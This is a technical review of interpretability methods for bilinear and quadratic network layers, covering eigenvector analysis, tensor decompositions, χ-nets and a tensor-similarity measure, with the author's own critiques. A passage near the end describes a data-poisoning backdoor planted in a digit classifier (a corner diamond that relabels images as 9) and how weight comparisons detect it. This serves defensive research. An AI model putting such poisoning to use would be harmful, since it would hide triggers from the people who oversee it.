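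Rust and colleagues do not treat the filters as the neuron's actual parts. They simulated a complex cell built from ten filters at five overlapping positions. The analysis found the right space of patterns, but it returned different filters from the ones used to build the cell. The returned filters closely resembled those of real cells. This is good evidence that clean, repeatable eigenvectors can come from a system whose components look different, and the same could be true of a digit classifier's strokes.

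Estimating filters from data can produce false ones. Some neurons seemed to have suppressive filters made of a few isolated bars. Simulations showed that these could be artefacts of using only black and white stimuli, because such patterns vary less in certain directions when they match an excitatory filter well. Rust and colleagues corrected for this effect and checked six neurons with normally distributed stimuli. The false filters seem similar to the speckled border pixels in overfitted digit eigenvectors, but those pixels are in the weights, not artefacts of estimation.

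The number of filters found also depends on the length of the recording. Rust and colleagues recorded an average of 229 spikes per stimulus dimension, and still describe their filter counts as a lower bound. An earlier study of cats found only two excitatory filters in most complex cells and no suppressive ones, probably because it used fewer spikes.

Researchers have since used the method on artificial networks too. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applied it to a model of the visual cortex, using 500,000 random colour frames, and found several excitatory and suppressive components in each of four example units. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) also applied spike-triggered analysis to artificial networks. Neither study needed a bilinear layer, because the method requires only inputs and outputs.

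### A quadratic fit to a ReLU network

When the weights are available, one can calculate the estimate instead of sampling it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the polynomial that best approximates a network with one hidden layer, in the sense of least squared error on normally distributed inputs. (Rigg also worked on the bilinear papers.) For standard normal inputs and a single output f(x), the matrix of the quadratic part is the average of

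½ f(x)(xxᵀ − I)

For a bilinear layer, this average is exactly Q. For any other network, its eigenvectors are the ones spike-triggered covariance would find if we treated f(x) as a firing rate and kept the component along the average stimulus. A ReLU neuron with weight vector w, bias b and output weight a contributes aφ(b/|w|)/(2|w|) times wwᵀ to the matrix, where φ is the standard normal density. So the quadratic part of a ReLU network is a signed sum of squares, one for each neuron.

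Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network on MNIST and fitted linear and quadratic approximations to it at many points during training. They measured the fit on artificial images drawn from a mixture of normal distributions with the same means and covariances as the ten digits. Solving for the quadratic fit exactly on this mixture would have taken too much computation, because an MNIST image has 307,720 products of two pixels and the covariance matrix of these products has about 95 billion entries. Instead, they started from the formula for standard normal inputs and adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The quadratic fit was therefore only partly closed-form and depended on these samples as well as the network's weights.

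At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. This isn't very surprising, because on standard normal inputs the best quadratic function already explains 96.7% of the variance of a single ReLU neuron without a bias, and the best linear function explains 73%. The change between about 500 and 1,000 training steps is more informative, because the linear approximation became much worse while the quadratic one stayed about as good. The network was therefore learning something that a quadratic function could capture but a linear one couldn't.

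Belrose and Rigg show the top eigenvector for the digit 3 over a very long training run. It starts as noise, looks most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, and later develops artefacts that they attribute to overfitting. One eigenvector for one digit is weak evidence compared with the galleries for bilinear classifiers, but it does show that a digit-like eigenvector can come from an ordinary ReLU network. The formulas also cover gated layers. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* decomposed such a layer by ignoring its gate. A least-squares fit would also measure how much this leaves out.

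Belrose and Rigg made the adversarial examples without using the eigenvectors. They applied singular value decomposition to the linear approximation's 784 by 10 matrix of coefficients, which gave ten directions in pixel space. Removing the first four from every test image brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten left it close to guessing, although a person could still read the digits. The linear approximation has to fail once all ten are removed, because it then gives every image the same scores, but the ReLU network didn't have to. Removing ten other directions along which digits vary strongly would show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to these ten.

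This result suggests that the 2006 advice about the linear term is important for ordinary networks. If a ReLU classifier depends so heavily on ten linear directions, the eigenvectors of its quadratic part can't fully explain it, even when they look like digits. A bilinear classifier without biases avoids this problem because it has no linear term.

### What an exact matrix adds

Taking the eigenvectors of one output's quadratic form is therefore an old method that isn't specific to one architecture, and the same is true of its main pitfalls. Belrose and Rigg describe their coefficients as a tensor, but the eigenvector they show comes from the matrix for one digit. In a bilinear layer, the quadratic form is the layer's actual output, and its matrix can be computed from the weights without stimuli or fitting. This advantage requires the network to be bilinear, as Pearce and colleagues acknowledge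 in their workshop paper.

If a border pixel is black in every image used for a fit, its coefficients don't affect the error, so the images can't determine them. A least-squares fit to such images could therefore miss the weights that make a classifier vulnerable to ink at the edge. Assuming standard normal inputs avoids this problem, but the approximation is then most accurate for images that look like static.

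An exact matrix also allows stronger guarantees. An approximation that explains 95% of the variance can still be badly wrong on a particular input, whereas the eigenvalue bound on truncation error in a bilinear layer holds for every input. Pearce and colleagues suggest using the weights left out of an explanation to prove limits on a layer's behaviour, though the eigenvalue bound is too loose for their digit classifiers.

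## Decomposing all outputs of a layer together

Nearly all the eigenvector results so far came from decomposing one interaction matrix at a time. The longer paper by Pearce and colleagues also describes a method that uses all of a layer's matrices at once, for cases where there is no meaningful output direction to start from. The method is a simple form of higher-order singular value decomposition, and they tried it on the one-layer digit classifier.

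### Ten matrices and one small table

The method starts by writing each of the ten 512 by 512 interaction matrices out as a single row of 262,144 numbers and stacking the rows into a matrix M. An ordinary singular value decomposition then gives

M = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢqᵢᵀ

where each uᵢ is a direction in the space of the ten scores, each qᵢ has 262,144 entries, and σᵢ measures the size of the component. Finally, one folds each qᵢ back into a 512 by 512 matrix and takes its eigenvectors.

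The only step that combines different digits can be done with a ten-by-ten table, G = MMᵀ. Its entry for digits k and l is the inner product of their matrices, meaning the sum of the products of matching entries, which equals tr(QₖQₗ). Since the qᵢ are perpendicular and have length one,

G = Σᵢ σᵢ²uᵢuᵢᵀ

so the output directions uᵢ are the eigenvectors of G. Each folded matrix is the weighted sum of the Qₖ, with the entries of uᵢ as weights, divided by σᵢ. That is just the interaction matrix for the output direction uᵢ on a different scale, so everything after the choice of direction is single-matrix algebra.

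If the layer's input is standard normal noise, the covariance between the scores for k and l is 2 tr(QₖQₗ), which is proportional to the table's entry for k and l. The directions uᵢ are therefore the principal components of the ten scores on this noise, ordered by how much the scores vary along them. The order could be different on real digits.

### Vertical and horizontal digits

The most important direction separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. An eigenvector of the corresponding matrix raises one group's scores and lowers the other's. The second direction also separates digits by whether their lines are vertical or horizontal, but it depends mostly on the stroke in the top half of the image.

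Later directions highlight parts of digits that seem meaningful but are harder to describe, and a single digit, such as the 5 or 6, sometimes dominates a direction. Pearce and colleagues conclude that the results are not particularly easier to interpret than those from decomposing each digit separately. They expect the method to become more useful, but also to require more computation, as the number of classes grows.

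Their verdict makes sense for ten classes. Ten scores have at most ten perpendicular directions, so the method replaces ten labeled spectra with ten that someone has to label. The result also depends on any matrix that all ten digits share, as the eigenvectors for single digits do. Subtracting the average of the ten matrices first would remove that shared matrix.

The cost need not be a serious obstacle. For the one-layer story model, with 4,096 possible next tokens and 1,024 inputs, M would have about 4.3 billion entries. But the inner product of two neurons' symmetrised matrices is

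½[(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)]

where w and v belong to one neuron and w′ and v′ to the other. The story model's 3,072 neurons give about 9.4 million of these numbers, and multiplying by the output weights on both sides turns them into G without building M.

### Two patterns that aren't perpendicular

In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues point out that eigenvectors of one matrix are always perpendicular, so a feature may be split among several of them, or an eigenvector may only make sense together with others. The longer paper adds that this is likely to matter most when many eigenvalues are large. The singular value decomposition has the same problem because it also makes the output directions perpendicular.

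A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a layer detects two patterns, a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1)/√2, which are 45 degrees apart. One output adds their squared matches and the other subtracts them:

Q₁ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ and Q₂ = aaᵀ − bbᵀ

Q₁ has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and Q₂ has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The eigenvectors of Q₁ are at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees from a, and those of Q₂ are at −22.5 and 67.5 degrees. All four are at least 22.5 degrees from both patterns. Because tr(Q₁Q₂) is zero, the table G is diagonal, with entries 3 and 1, and its eigenvectors are the two original outputs. The higher-order decomposition therefore returns the same four eigenvectors.

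Combining the matrices differently, as the product Q₁Q₂⁻¹, recovers the patterns. This product has rows (1, −2) and (0, −1). Multiplying it by a gives a, and by b gives −b, so both patterns are eigenvectors.

To see why, let A be the matrix with columns a and b. Then Q₁ = AD₁Aᵀ and Q₂ = AD₂Aᵀ, where the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold each pattern's weights in the two outputs. The factors Aᵀ cancel in the product:

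Q₁Q₂⁻¹ = AD₁D₂⁻¹A⁻¹

The product's eigenvectors are the columns of A, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of a pattern's two weights, here 1 and −1. The product isn't symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular.

In the reverse order, the product Q₂⁻¹Q₁ has eigenvectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). Each is perpendicular to one pattern, so it activates only the other, as the adversarial masks were designed to do. These eigenvectors solve Q₁v = λQ₂v. Karampatziakis and Mineiro applied the same equation to pairs of digits in 2013, with averages over images in place of weights. Finding a and b therefore requires two matrices but no tensor notation.

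### When the parts are unique

Q₁ alone would not be enough to identify a and b, because of the freedom to rotate squares that Berkes and Wiskott warned about. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) describes this as a common problem for matrix factorisations. With both outputs, any two patterns that reproduce Q₁ and Q₂ must be eigenvectors of Q₁Q₂⁻¹. This matrix has two different eigenvalues, so the patterns are fixed up to scale.

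The general version writes every interaction matrix as a weighted sum of the same squares,

Qₖ = Σᵣ pₖᵣqᵣqᵣᵀ

where pᵣ, the list of weights for pattern qᵣ, has one entry per output. This is a canonical polyadic decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of three-way products of vectors. Jennrich's algorithm finds it by taking two random weighted sums of the Qₖ, multiplying one by the pseudoinverse of the other, and reading the patterns qᵣ from the eigenvectors. Linear equations then give the weights. This works, and the answer is unique, if the qᵣ are linearly independent and no two of the pᵣ are parallel. (The name seems to be a historical mistake. According to *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024), Richard Harshman's original paper credits Jennrich with a uniqueness theorem and with a different algorithm.)

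Joseph Kruskal's condition from 1977 allows slightly more parts. Let k_q be the largest number such that every set of k_q patterns is linearly independent, and define k_p in the same way for the lists of weights. A decomposition into N squares is unique if

2k_q + k_p ≥ 2N + 2

With 512 inputs and ten outputs, typical weights satisfy this for up to 516 squares. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for networks of squared neurons that gives the same limit. Its running example has two squared neurons and two outputs, much like a and b. With a single output, the paper's condition requires neurons that use cubes or higher powers instead of squares.

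By contrast, the higher-order singular value decomposition belongs to the Tucker family. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) describes this family as having no uniqueness properties. The directions the method finds can still be well defined, but only because it requires them to be perpendicular, as with eigenvectors.

The requirement that no two lists of weights be parallel determines whether we can separate the two overlapping slants of the 1, which earlier produced eigenvectors showing their sum and difference. If both slants affect all ten scores in the same proportions, their lists are parallel, and adding the other nine matrices doesn't help separate them. If one slant lowers the score for 7 more than the other does, they can be separated in principle, but Vijayaraghavan's error bounds get worse as the lists become more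 nearly parallel.

### The neurons are already one such sum

Each neuron in a bilinear layer contributes the product of its output weights p and its vectors w and v, so the layer's weights are already a sum of three-way products. A method that recovered a unique decomposition of this kind might just return the neurons.

Symmetrising complicates this slightly, because representing one neuron then usually requires two squares. Their output weights differ only in sign and scale, which violates the condition that no two lists be parallel. The natural unit is therefore the product (w·x)(v·x), and the corresponding tensor method is block-term decomposition, which writes the tensor as a sum of low-rank blocks.

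Jennrich's argument extends to these blocks. A neuron's two squares have the same ratio of weights in any two combinations of outputs, so they share an eigenvalue whose eigenvectors span the plane of w and v. If all the vectors w and v are linearly independent and no two neurons have parallel output weights, the layer's outputs determine its neurons, up to order and scale.

With 512 inputs, this argument covers at most 256 neurons, but the digit classifier has 512. Its neurons have 528,384 free parameters after allowing for rescaling, while the ten symmetric matrices have 1,313,280 independent entries. Since there are fewer parameters than entries, the neurons could be unique, but this count doesn't prove it.

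If the terms of the shortest sum are the layer's own neurons, the decomposition would be exact, but researchers would learn nothing from it that they couldn't read from W, V and P. The parts of a unique decomposition aren't necessarily meaningful. A unique decomposition would be more informative if training had spread a few simple products over many neurons, because the shortest sum would then have fewer terms than the layer has neurons.

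The features a person would recognise may also outnumber the neurons or the input dimensions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. This works if few features are active at once. The paper illustrates it with five directions in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

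The outputs of a quadratic layer would not uniquely determine these five directions. If one output adds their squares with equal weights, its matrix is 2.5 times the identity, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. More outputs wouldn't help, because a quadratic form in two variables has only three coefficients. The five squares are therefore linearly dependent, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same outputs. A quadratic form in 512 dimensions has many more coefficients, but uniqueness still has limits that depend on the number of outputs.

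### Finding a shorter description

For a trained layer, the useful decomposition would probably be approximate, with far fewer parts than neurons. Approximation is harder for tensors than for matrices. One can truncate an eigendecomposition because the best approximation with ten eigenvectors contains the best one with nine. Vijayaraghavan warns that the best single term for approximating a tensor may not be in the best pair, so changing the number of parts can change all of them. Finding the minimum number of parts is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

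A best approximation may not even exist, and Tarasov and colleagues point out that this isn't confined to rare exceptions. Take a layer with outputs x₁² and 2x₁x₂, and try to build both from two squares, x₁² and (x₁ + εx₂)². The first output is exact. For the second,

[(x₁ + εx₂)² − x₁²]/ε = 2x₁x₂ + εx₂²

As ε shrinks, the error shrinks too, but the weights 1/ε grow without limit and the two patterns become almost identical. No pair of squares gives both outputs exactly, so a fitting procedure would produce two huge, nearly cancelling terms that would be hopeless to interpret. Two bilinear neurons, x₁·x₁ and x₁·x₂, give the outputs exactly.

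*Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for exactly decomposing every tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition. The algorithm also works under a broader condition that is easy to check once the decomposition is found, so one can certify that the decomposition is unique. But its guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and an exact decomposition, so it doesn't cover approximating a trained layer with a few terms.

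No published work appears to apply a uniqueness-based decomposition to a trained bilinear layer. Arefin and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic targets. Pearce and colleagues only suggest decomposing the tensor with sparse dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, to avoid requiring perpendicular directions, as eigendecomposition does.

The digit classifier would be a good place to start. About ten eigenvectors per digit, or a hundred squares in total, recover nearly all of its accuracy. One could fit a smaller set of products shared by all ten digits, with a penalty on large weights to prevent terms that nearly cancel. The set would be useful if it matched that accuracy and contained much the same products after a second training run.

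## Networks with several bilinear layers

In a network with two bilinear layers, the second layer's input is a quadratic function of the image, so that layer's eigenvectors no longer correspond to patterns of pixels. To handle this, Pearce and colleagues worked backwards one layer at a time in their workshop paper. Two later methods, χ-nets (2025) and tensor similarity (2026), use the weights of all the layers together.

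### A tree of eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier of width 300 with two bilinear layers. Let x be the embedded image and h the first layer's output. For a given digit, the second layer's interaction matrix has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each vᵢ is a direction in the first layer's output space, so it can serve as an output direction there. That gives another interaction matrix, with eigenvectors wᵢⱼ and eigenvalues μᵢⱼ, and the digit's score is exactly

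Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(wᵢⱼ·x)²)²

The embedding turns each wᵢⱼ into a picture, as in a one-layer classifier. The result is a tree with the digit at the top, 300 branches below it and 300 pictures under each branch, or 90,000 pictures per digit. Each further layer multiplies the number of pictures by the width, so a network of width 512 with 12 layers would have more than 10³² pictures per digit. Pearce and colleagues expect the full tree to be useful mainly for studying small models. According to the discussion under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into similarly rapid growth in 2022 when it split ordinary networks into polynomial terms of different orders.

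For most digits, the second layer has one prominent positive eigenvalue, with eigenvector p, and one prominent negative eigenvalue, with eigenvector n. In the tree for the 6, the first-layer eigenvectors that raise p·h have sharp lines specific to a 6, and those that lower it have vague shapes unlike a 6. The ones that raise n·h have sharp lines that don't belong to a 6, and the ones that lower it look vaguely like a 6. The tree for the 9 shows the same pattern. Replacing p by −p would swap the eigenvectors that raise p·h with those that lower it, so only the contrast between the two groups matters.

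Pearce and colleagues suggest that this arrangement separates real 6s from near misses. An image that only roughly resembles a 6 activates the vague 6 shapes under n, which lowers the score. A real 6 may do so too, but it also matches the sharp lines under p strongly enough to outweigh the reduction. They report no test of this hypothesis.

The algebra gives a neater version of the idea. Let S and V be the total activations of the sharp and vague 6 shapes, and S′ and V′ those of the sharp and vague shapes of other digits. Then p·h is roughly S − V′ and n·h is roughly S′ − V. If the two eigenvalues have the same size λ, together they contribute

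λ(S − V′)² − λ(S′ − V)² = λ[(S + V) − (S′ + V′)] × [(S + S′) − (V + V′)]

The first factor measures how much more the image looks like a 6 than like other digits. The second measures how much better the image matches sharp shapes than vague ones. A clear 6 makes both factors positive, while a rough 6 makes the second negative and lowers the score, as the hypothesis predicts. But an image that vaguely resembles another digit makes both factors negative, which raises the score for 6. Either such images are rare or the smaller eigenvectors correct for them. Computing the two factors on test images would show which is true and also test the hypothesis.

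Although the pattern depends on both layers, finding it took only repeated eigendecompositions of single symmetric matrices.

### One set of directions for each connection

The tree is very repetitive because the method decomposes each first-layer matrix separately, even though the matrices for all ten digits are weighted sums of the same 300 slices. Dooms and colleagues instead look for a single set of directions, shared by every digit, at each connection between layers.

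The χ-net (short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network") is a stack of bilinear layers between an embedding and an unembedding. Each layer receives a constant 1 along with the previous layer's output. The constant lets a three-layer network compute terms of every degree up to eight, rather than only terms of degree eight.

One can unfold such a network into a branching diagram. The third layer multiplies two copies of the second layer's output. These need four copies of the first layer's output, which need eight copies of the image. All copies of a layer have the same weights. Dooms and colleagues analyse the unfolded network with an algorithm they call ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

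Orthogonalisation starts at the input and works upwards. It flattens each layer into a matrix M, with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and factors it as M = RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one. Q becomes the new layer, and R moves into the next layer, which applies it to both copies of its input. The network still computes the same function, but by the end the sizes of the weights are all in the unembedding.

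In the one-layer classifiers, inserting an invertible matrix after the embedding and undoing it in the next layer would change the eigenvalues without changing the scores. Orthogonalisation prevents this because the coordinates can then only be rotated, which doesn't change the eigenvalues.

Diagonalisation starts at the output and works back down through the layers. Let U be the new unembedding, with one row per digit. The Gram matrix at the last connection is G = UᵀU. For a unit vector v at that connection, vᵀGv is the squared size of v's effect on the ten digit scores. Ordering the eigenvectors of G by eigenvalue therefore ranks those directions by the size of their effect on the output.

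For the next connection down, use those eigenvectors as coordinates and let γₖ be their eigenvalues. If Fₖ is the layer's interaction matrix for the kth eigenvector, the new Gram matrix is

G = Σₖ γₖFₖ²

Since vᵀFₖ²v = |Fₖv|², a direction ranks highly if it interacts strongly with other inputs to produce something that later layers use. The same formula then applies to the layer below. The unfolded network has many other branches, but orthogonalisation makes them all cancel out of this calculation.

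With one layer and one output, G is the square of the interaction matrix Q, so it has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ² instead of λ. For a one-layer digit classifier, G is the sum of the squares of the ten interaction matrices, so ODT becomes a joint decomposition. Squaring discards the signs of the eigenvalues, and the shared directions generally aren't eigenvectors of any single digit's interaction matrix.

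Truncation keeps the top directions at each connection and deletes the rest from the layers on either side. The squared error in the network's full tensor is at most the sum of the dropped eigenvalues, with those at each connection counted once for every copy of that connection in the unfolded network. A three-layer network has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 copies in total. The paper states its condition in terms of squared eigenvalues, which is too weak. A single matrix with many small singular values is a counterexample. The bound covers the weights, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss for future work.

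ODT avoids the tree's exponential growth. At width 256, a three-layer tree would have almost 17 million pictures per digit, while ODT gives at most 256 directions at each of four connections. ODT's running time grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of width, but for wide models memory becomes the limit before running time does.

### House numbers in three layers

Dooms and colleagues tested χ-nets on SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. They converted the images to greyscale and added noise during training. SVHN is much harder than MNIST, and a linear classifier gets only 23% right.

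With one to four layers, the χ-nets reached test accuracies of 83.8%, 84.2%, 85.4% and 86.5%. ReLU networks of the same depths reached 85.7%, 86.4%, 87.3% and 88.0%. The χ-nets were therefore 1.5 to 2.2 points behind at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal. The χ-nets also sometimes stopped improving with more passes through the data when the ReLU networks didn't.

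The detailed analysis covers the three-layer network. Removing about 70% of its dimensions left the accuracy unchanged, and removing about 90% lowered it slightly. Some of these dimensions could be removed whatever the network had learned, because its ten scores can depend on at most ten of the 256 directions entering the unembedding. Removing the other 246 doesn't change any output, and they make up 24% of the total if all four connections count equally.

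The loss behaved more strangely, dipping at around 90% removal. Dooms and colleagues suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing only part of the tail unbalances it. They say they aren't certain of the cause.

They also compared ODT with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of each layer's weights separately, using an effective dimension that estimates how many directions matter at each connection.

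| Connection | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

These large differences need some interpretation. The last row mostly reflects the limit of ten directions, which any method that takes the unembedding into account would find. In the first two rows, the constant input dominates. To compute a linear function of the image, a three-layer network takes the image from one of its eight copies of the input and the constant from the other seven, so the constant gets seven eighths of the weight at the first connection. An effective dimension of 2.1 therefore doesn't mean that the network uses only two patterns.

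Dooms and colleagues report that leaving out the constant gives about 14 for all layers, and they think this reflects the dataset itself. The figure can't apply to the last connection, where the maximum is ten. Fourteen is still far below 83 or 166, and this is the best evidence that the cross-layer calculation found something. Each layer computes many things that later layers hardly use, and its own weights don't show which ones.

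### Why the digits could be traced back to pixels

In the first two layers, interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the interaction matrices' norm. Multiplying an input by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly add up patterns from the embedding. Some of these patterns look like rough digits and others like edge detectors. The third layer's matrices are denser and combine many of the learned features.

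This makes it possible to draw the third layer's eigenvectors. If the first two layers were exactly linear, the third layer's input would be h = c + Az for an image z, with a fixed vector c and a fixed matrix A. Then for an eigenvector v

v·h = v·c + (Aᵀv)·z

and Aᵀv has one entry per pixel. Dooms and colleagues traced each digit's eigenvectors back in this way. The top positive one usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the second shows its most distinctive stroke. The negative ones again show strokes that would turn one digit into another, such as the stroke that closes the top of a 5 and makes it look like a 9. These are much the same kinds of pattern that Pearce and colleagues found in one-layer classifiers, now in a deeper network and on photographs.

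These pictures are approximate, unlike the one-layer pictures, because they leave out the quadratic part of the first two layers. The 90% figure also depends on the units for brightness. If every pixel value were ten times as large, the same function would need linear weights a tenth as large and quadratic weights a hundredth as large, which would make the layers look more linear. A more direct test would be to delete the quadratic terms from the first two layers and measure the accuracy.

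Accuracy would probably drop only slightly. Without those terms, the network is a one-layer bilinear classifier, and a χ-net trained with one layer is only 1.6 points less accurate than one with three. Because the extra layers add so little, SVHN is a weak test of whether the method can explain deep computation.

The matrix A is the derivative of the first two layers at a completely black image. Anyone could compute it with the chain rule, so ODT wasn't strictly necessary for the pictures. ODT showed that a linear approximation was worth trying, and it determined the coordinates in which to take the eigenvectors.

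Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper networks with more complicated interactions may be harder to interpret. A commenter on Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' online summary of their work is more pessimistic, pointing out that although ODT leaves fewer directions to examine, dense connections between the layers make later features hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the directions helps somewhat, but they have to stay perpendicular, which limits how sparse the connections can become.

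### Comparing whole networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced tensor similarity in May 2026. It measures how similar two networks' functions are with a number between −1 and 1, and it isn't an eigendecomposition.

Comparing weights directly doesn't work well because different weights can give the same function. For example, a neuron with weight vectors w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and so does a neuron with the two vectors swapped, but the cosine similarity of their weights is zero. Comparing outputs on a dataset avoids this problem but misses differences that don't show up on that dataset. Tensor similarity compares the functions themselves, using only the weights.

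For one bilinear layer without biases, the measure reduces to the formula given earlier for a single digit's score, and a short calculation shows why. Let A and B be the two networks' interaction matrices for the same output, and let x be standard normal. The average of (xᵀAx)(xᵀBx) is the sum of AᵢⱼBₖₗ times the average of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ, which has one contribution for each way of pairing up the four indices. Pairing i with j and k with l gives tr(A) tr(B). The other two pairings each give tr(AB), because the matrices are symmetric. The total is

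2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B)

The measure sums this over all outputs, then divides by the square root of the product of two similar sums, each comparing one of the networks with itself. The formula is different for networks with biases, because the constant input isn't random.

The measure still depends on the eigenvectors. If A has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and B has eigenvectors wⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, then tr(AB) is the sum of λᵢμⱼ(vᵢ·wⱼ)². Rotations among eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues therefore barely affect the measure.

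Deep networks need something more, because their full tensors are too large to write down. For three layers of width 256, the tensor for one output would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries even without the constants. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building it by working upwards with a small table G, which records how similar each hidden output of one network is to each hidden output of the other. The table starts as the identity matrix. For a neuron with weights w and v in the first network and one with weights w′ and v′ in the second, the next layer's comparison is

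(wᵀGw′)(vᵀGv′) + (wᵀGv′)(vᵀGw′)

The two output matrices then combine these numbers into a new table. Adding up the diagonal of the top layer's table compares the whole networks, and the computation this takes grows only in proportion to their depth.

The version of the recursion in the paper's appendix doesn't quite match the formula. For one layer, it gives 2 tr(AB) and leaves out tr(A) tr(B). For the outputs x₁² and x₂², it gives a similarity of zero, while averaging over normal inputs gives one third, because the outputs are never negative.

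A larger problem appears with two layers. One network can compute x₁x₂ in its first layer and square it in the second, while another computes x₁² and x₂² first and then multiplies them. Both give x₁²x₂² for every input, but the recursion gives a similarity of zero because x₁x₂ is orthogonal to both x₁² and x₂² at the first layer. Adding the missing trace term to each layer wouldn't help, since the matrix for x₁x₂ has trace zero.

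Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that for deep networks they account only for reorderings of inputs within each layer, because accounting for all reorderings would require building the whole tensor. Two deep networks with a score of 1 therefore compute the same function up to a positive factor, but two with a low score may do so too. This falls short of the paper's aim that the score shouldn't depend on how a mechanism is distributed across layers. The limitation probably matters less for checkpoints from a single training run, whose layers are likely to divide the computation in similar ways.

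### Forgetting, modular addition, a backdoor and a language model

Three of the paper's four main experiments use a single bilinear layer, so they need only the one-layer formula and sums over pairs of matrices.

In the first experiment, a classifier learned SVHN digits in stages, starting with 0 to 4 and then adding one digit at a time. After a control stage with all ten digits, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues removed the 9s from the training data and later put them back. Accuracy was between 83% and 85% at every stage. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without, while comparisons of weights or outputs separated them much less clearly. For the digit 9 alone, the matrix after removal resembled the matrices from the stages before 9s were added, and its similarity to those from the stages with 9s was near zero.

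The change described as catastrophic forgetting may be partly suppression. When the training data contain no 9s, the loss still pushes down the score for 9 on every image. This pressure could change the matrix for 9 a great deal even if the layer's neurons could still detect the strokes of a 9.

A more impressive follow-up used a second network with a different random start and measured the change in its weights tensor from before it learned the digit 9 to after. Comparing the original network with this change gave the same rise, fall and recovery, so the two networks must have learned the digit in similar ways.

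The second experiment used addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. A layer with 64 neurons trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks can solve this task by representing numbers as angles, and a bilinear layer suits that solution because

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network fitted its training pairs almost at once, but its accuracy on the other pairs jumped from chance to perfect only much later, a delay known as grokking. Tensor similarity showed three periods: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the network kept changing after the jump, which accuracy couldn't show because it was already perfect. The frequencies the network used for the angles settled only near the end of training.

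In the third experiment, they planted a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and labelling those images as 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They measured detection by Δ, the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

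| Comparison | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images containing the diamond. Getting the figure for the digit 9 requires knowing which digit to check, though Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that one could identify the digit by splitting the change among all the digits. Most of the change would be in the 9 and some in the 4, perhaps because the two look alike. A fairer test of detection would include a network given the same amount of extra training on clean images, since ordinary training also changes the weights. The method also needs a checkpoint from before the attack, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

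They also point out that the score shows where two networks differ but not what the difference is. Subtracting the matrix for 9 before the attack from the one after it gives another symmetric matrix, whose leading eigenvectors might well show the diamond. The paper doesn't try this.

Only the fourth experiment used a deep network, a language model with 2.9 million parameters and two layers of bilinear attention. It followed the model through 101 checkpoints and about 3.9 billion tokens of text. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues didn't investigate what changed at the transitions.

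Some of those transitions may have little to do with language, because the measure weights every direction of input, including those that real text never produces. A reader of the online summary objected that differences on random strings could dominate the score. The reply was that seeing such differences is an advantage, and that one could use the covariance of a real dataset instead.

In a separate check on small one-layer networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared tensor similarity with the similarity of outputs on nine kinds of random input. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight kinds and 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four input numbers was always −10, which left many weights with no effect on the answer.

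Ordinary networks have no equivalent calculation. Tarasov and colleagues explain that the three weight matrices of a SwiGLU layer can be stacked into a three-index array, but the index that selects the matrix plays no part in the layer's computation. The array just stores the weights, unlike a bilinear tensor, which determines what the layer does.

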